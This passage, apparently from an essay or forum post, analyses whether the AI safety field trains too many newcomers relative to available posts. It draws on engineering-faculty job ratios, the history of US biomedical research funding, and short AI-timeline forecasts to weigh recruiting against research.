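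Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. These are some of their averages:

| Field | R₀ | Chance of a professorship |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental engineering | 17.3 | 6% |
| Metallurgical and materials | 15.4 | 6% |
| Nuclear | 14.8 | 7% |
| Biomedical | 12.1 | 8% |
| All engineering | 8.1 | 12% |
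| Mining | 4.5 | 22% |
| Architectural | 2.5 | 40% |

The figures for single fields are rough. Some universities, for example, report environmental engineers together with civil engineers, and merging the overlapping categories brings R₀ down to 6.3. Architectural and mining engineering are so small that a few more or fewer graduates can change the result.

Discover's blog post *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates* reasonably objects that many PhDs don't want to be professors, so an R₀ well above one may be healthy. Roy and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. If half of engineering PhDs want one, about four people compete for each post instead of eight. The objection also applies to AI safety, where a student who takes a BlueDot course and then works in public health hasn't necessarily failed.

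The one-in-eight figure also assumes that universities never add posts. If one professor in 20 leaves each year and the number of posts grows at a yearly rate g, a graduate's chance is

(1 + 20g) ÷ R₀.

With R₀ at 8.1, posts would have to grow by about 36% a year for every graduate to get one.

Growth can hide a surplus of trainees in AI safety in the same way. In the supervision example, each senior researcher finishes training one junior a year, or 20 over a 20-year career, which is a higher R₀ than environmental engineering's. While the field grows by 26% a year, about 31% of those juniors can become supervisors. At 5% growth only 10% can, and if growth stops, 5% can. Juniors' prospects would worsen this much even if each supervisor kept training the same number of people equally well.

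American biomedical research had a similar growth phase, and Bourne (2013), in *The writing on the wall*, calls the system "addicted to expansion". Bourne reports that the budget of its main funder, a government agency called the National Institutes of Health (NIH), rose from $1.06 billion in 1970 to $28.6 billion in 2005. Universities competed for the money by hiring more investigators, building more laboratories and attracting more trainees, which increased the demand for grants.

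From about 1990, demand for research money grew much faster than the supply, and the gap widened after 2003, when a rapid doubling of the NIH budget ended. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) estimates that by 2014 the NIH had at least 25% less to spend, adjusted for inflation, than in 2003. The share of grant applications it could fund fell from around 30% to the low teens. Scientists spent more time writing applications and proposed safer projects. PhDs who got a tenure-track job were, on average, 37 when they got it.

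*Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* mentions a 1998 Research Council report that recommended "restraint" in the growth of graduate student numbers, and a later article by the journalist Beryl Lieff Benderly that compared the system to a Ponzi scheme. Graduate schools kept growing anyway. *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career* reports that universities awarded 100,000 doctorates and created 16,000 professorships between 2005 and 2009.

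Alberts and colleagues think reform stalled because the system produced great science and suited established scientists, who had the most influence. Poor job prospects didn't put off enough applicants. Many came from countries where their prospects were worse, and others simply wanted to make discoveries or improve people's health. The system had "no built-in regulator", so it absorbed every budget increase and soon needed another. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* reports that when about 30 scientific leaders discussed the group's proposals, they agreed about the problems but not the solutions, and that cutting the number of PhD students was especially controversial.

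AI safety shares some of these features. Its applicants care about the cause and will accept bad odds, and the people best placed to call for less recruiting often run recruiting programmes. The biomedical example also suggests that knowing about a surplus isn't enough to end it. That is a reason to agree on a stopping rule while the field is still growing and nobody's job depends on the answer.

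But the comparison fails in one important way, because PhD students and postdocs do most of the research in American biomedicine. *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs* (Bourne, 2013) criticizes the assumption that trainees should be the research workforce, because it keeps increasing laboratories' demand for them. Still, a PhD student who never gets an academic job has produced several years of research. A MATS fellow produces a few months' worth, and a student organizer who leaves the field may produce none. A surplus of recruiters would therefore serve AI safety less well than a surplus of PhDs has served biology.

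Growth should be easier to stop in AI safety than in biomedicine, however. Training takes months instead of most of a decade, so programmes can respond to a shortage of jobs before thousands more people have committed themselves. A few foundations also pay for most of the recruiting, so they could cut it back with a handful of decisions. In biomedicine, hundreds of universities would each have to give up some cheap labour and trust their rivals to do the same.

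### If AI soon does the research

Some forecasts leave very little time to switch from recruiting to research. The AI Futures Project publishes predictions about AI progress. In spring 2026, one of its forecasters moved their median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when AI would be so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. By November, in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

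A deadline like this affects new recruiters much sooner than new researchers, because their recruits need training too. If training takes 5 to 9 months, as Kairos estimates for its most promising participants, and a recruiter brings in two people a year, the switching rule gives these limits:

| Length of training | Last useful time to start as a researcher | Last time when becoming a recruiter adds more researchers |
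|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months before the deadline | 16 months before |
| 9 months | 9 months before the deadline | 24 months before |

If the deadline is the end of 2027, someone who joins at the end of 2026 has 12 months. That is enough time to become a researcher, but not enough to make becoming a recruiter worthwhile. If recruiters bring in only one person a year, the limits in the last column rise to 22 and 30 months. The Generator Residency hoped to place most of its job-seeking residents by August 2027, so the last of those placed would have about four months before the deadline.

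Existing recruiters, by contrast, have already been trained, and many would need a long time to become good researchers, so they should probably keep recruiting researchers until a few months before the deadline. Anyone who believes the short forecasts should therefore object much more to training new recruiters than to running SPAR.

Kairos once worried that people early in their careers would take too long to be useful, and considered moving much of its effort elsewhere. It changed its mind when it saw its best participants moving into the field faster. The estimate for SPAR covers only about the top tenth of participants, so most people presumably take longer. Kairos thinks people are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency, which has led some to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Starting sooner doesn't mean they have learned faster, and if the forecasts behind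 that urgency are wrong, those who dropped out may wish they had finished their degrees.

Bergal's commenters argued about the same problem after one of them guessed that half of the coming year's entrants would never catch up with AI at research. In answer to a separate question, Bergal said that people often begin doing useful work within a year, and someone else added that even high-school students sometimes manage it.

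A more radical reply was that research accounts for very little of the field's impact. If people in AI safety do the most good by explaining the risks, or by building tools that help countries and companies coordinate, their work could still matter after AI overtakes them at research.

The first commenter accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but thought people who couldn't contribute to research would still struggle. Mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them, so they would get fewer chances to advance. The commenter expected that a newcomer who knew little about AI safety would soon be managing a group of AI agents, a job another agent could also do. The other person couldn't see how this would stop anyone from talking to policymakers or writing well about the risks.

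They were partly talking about different jobs. A student who wants to run experiments has good reason to worry that AI will overtake her within a year, since her mentor may prefer to use an agent. A former civil servant who can explain AI to ministers has less reason to worry, because ministers will probably want to hear from people for some time. If that is right, forecasts of short timelines are a reason to recruit fewer beginners for research and more experienced people for policy. They are a weak reason to recruit people to run introductory courses.

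The forecasts also depend on policy. If governments or companies delayed the arrival of such AI by a year, to the end of 2028, someone who joined now would have 24 months. By the figures in the table, becoming a recruiter would then be worthwhile if training took five months and would just break even if it took nine.
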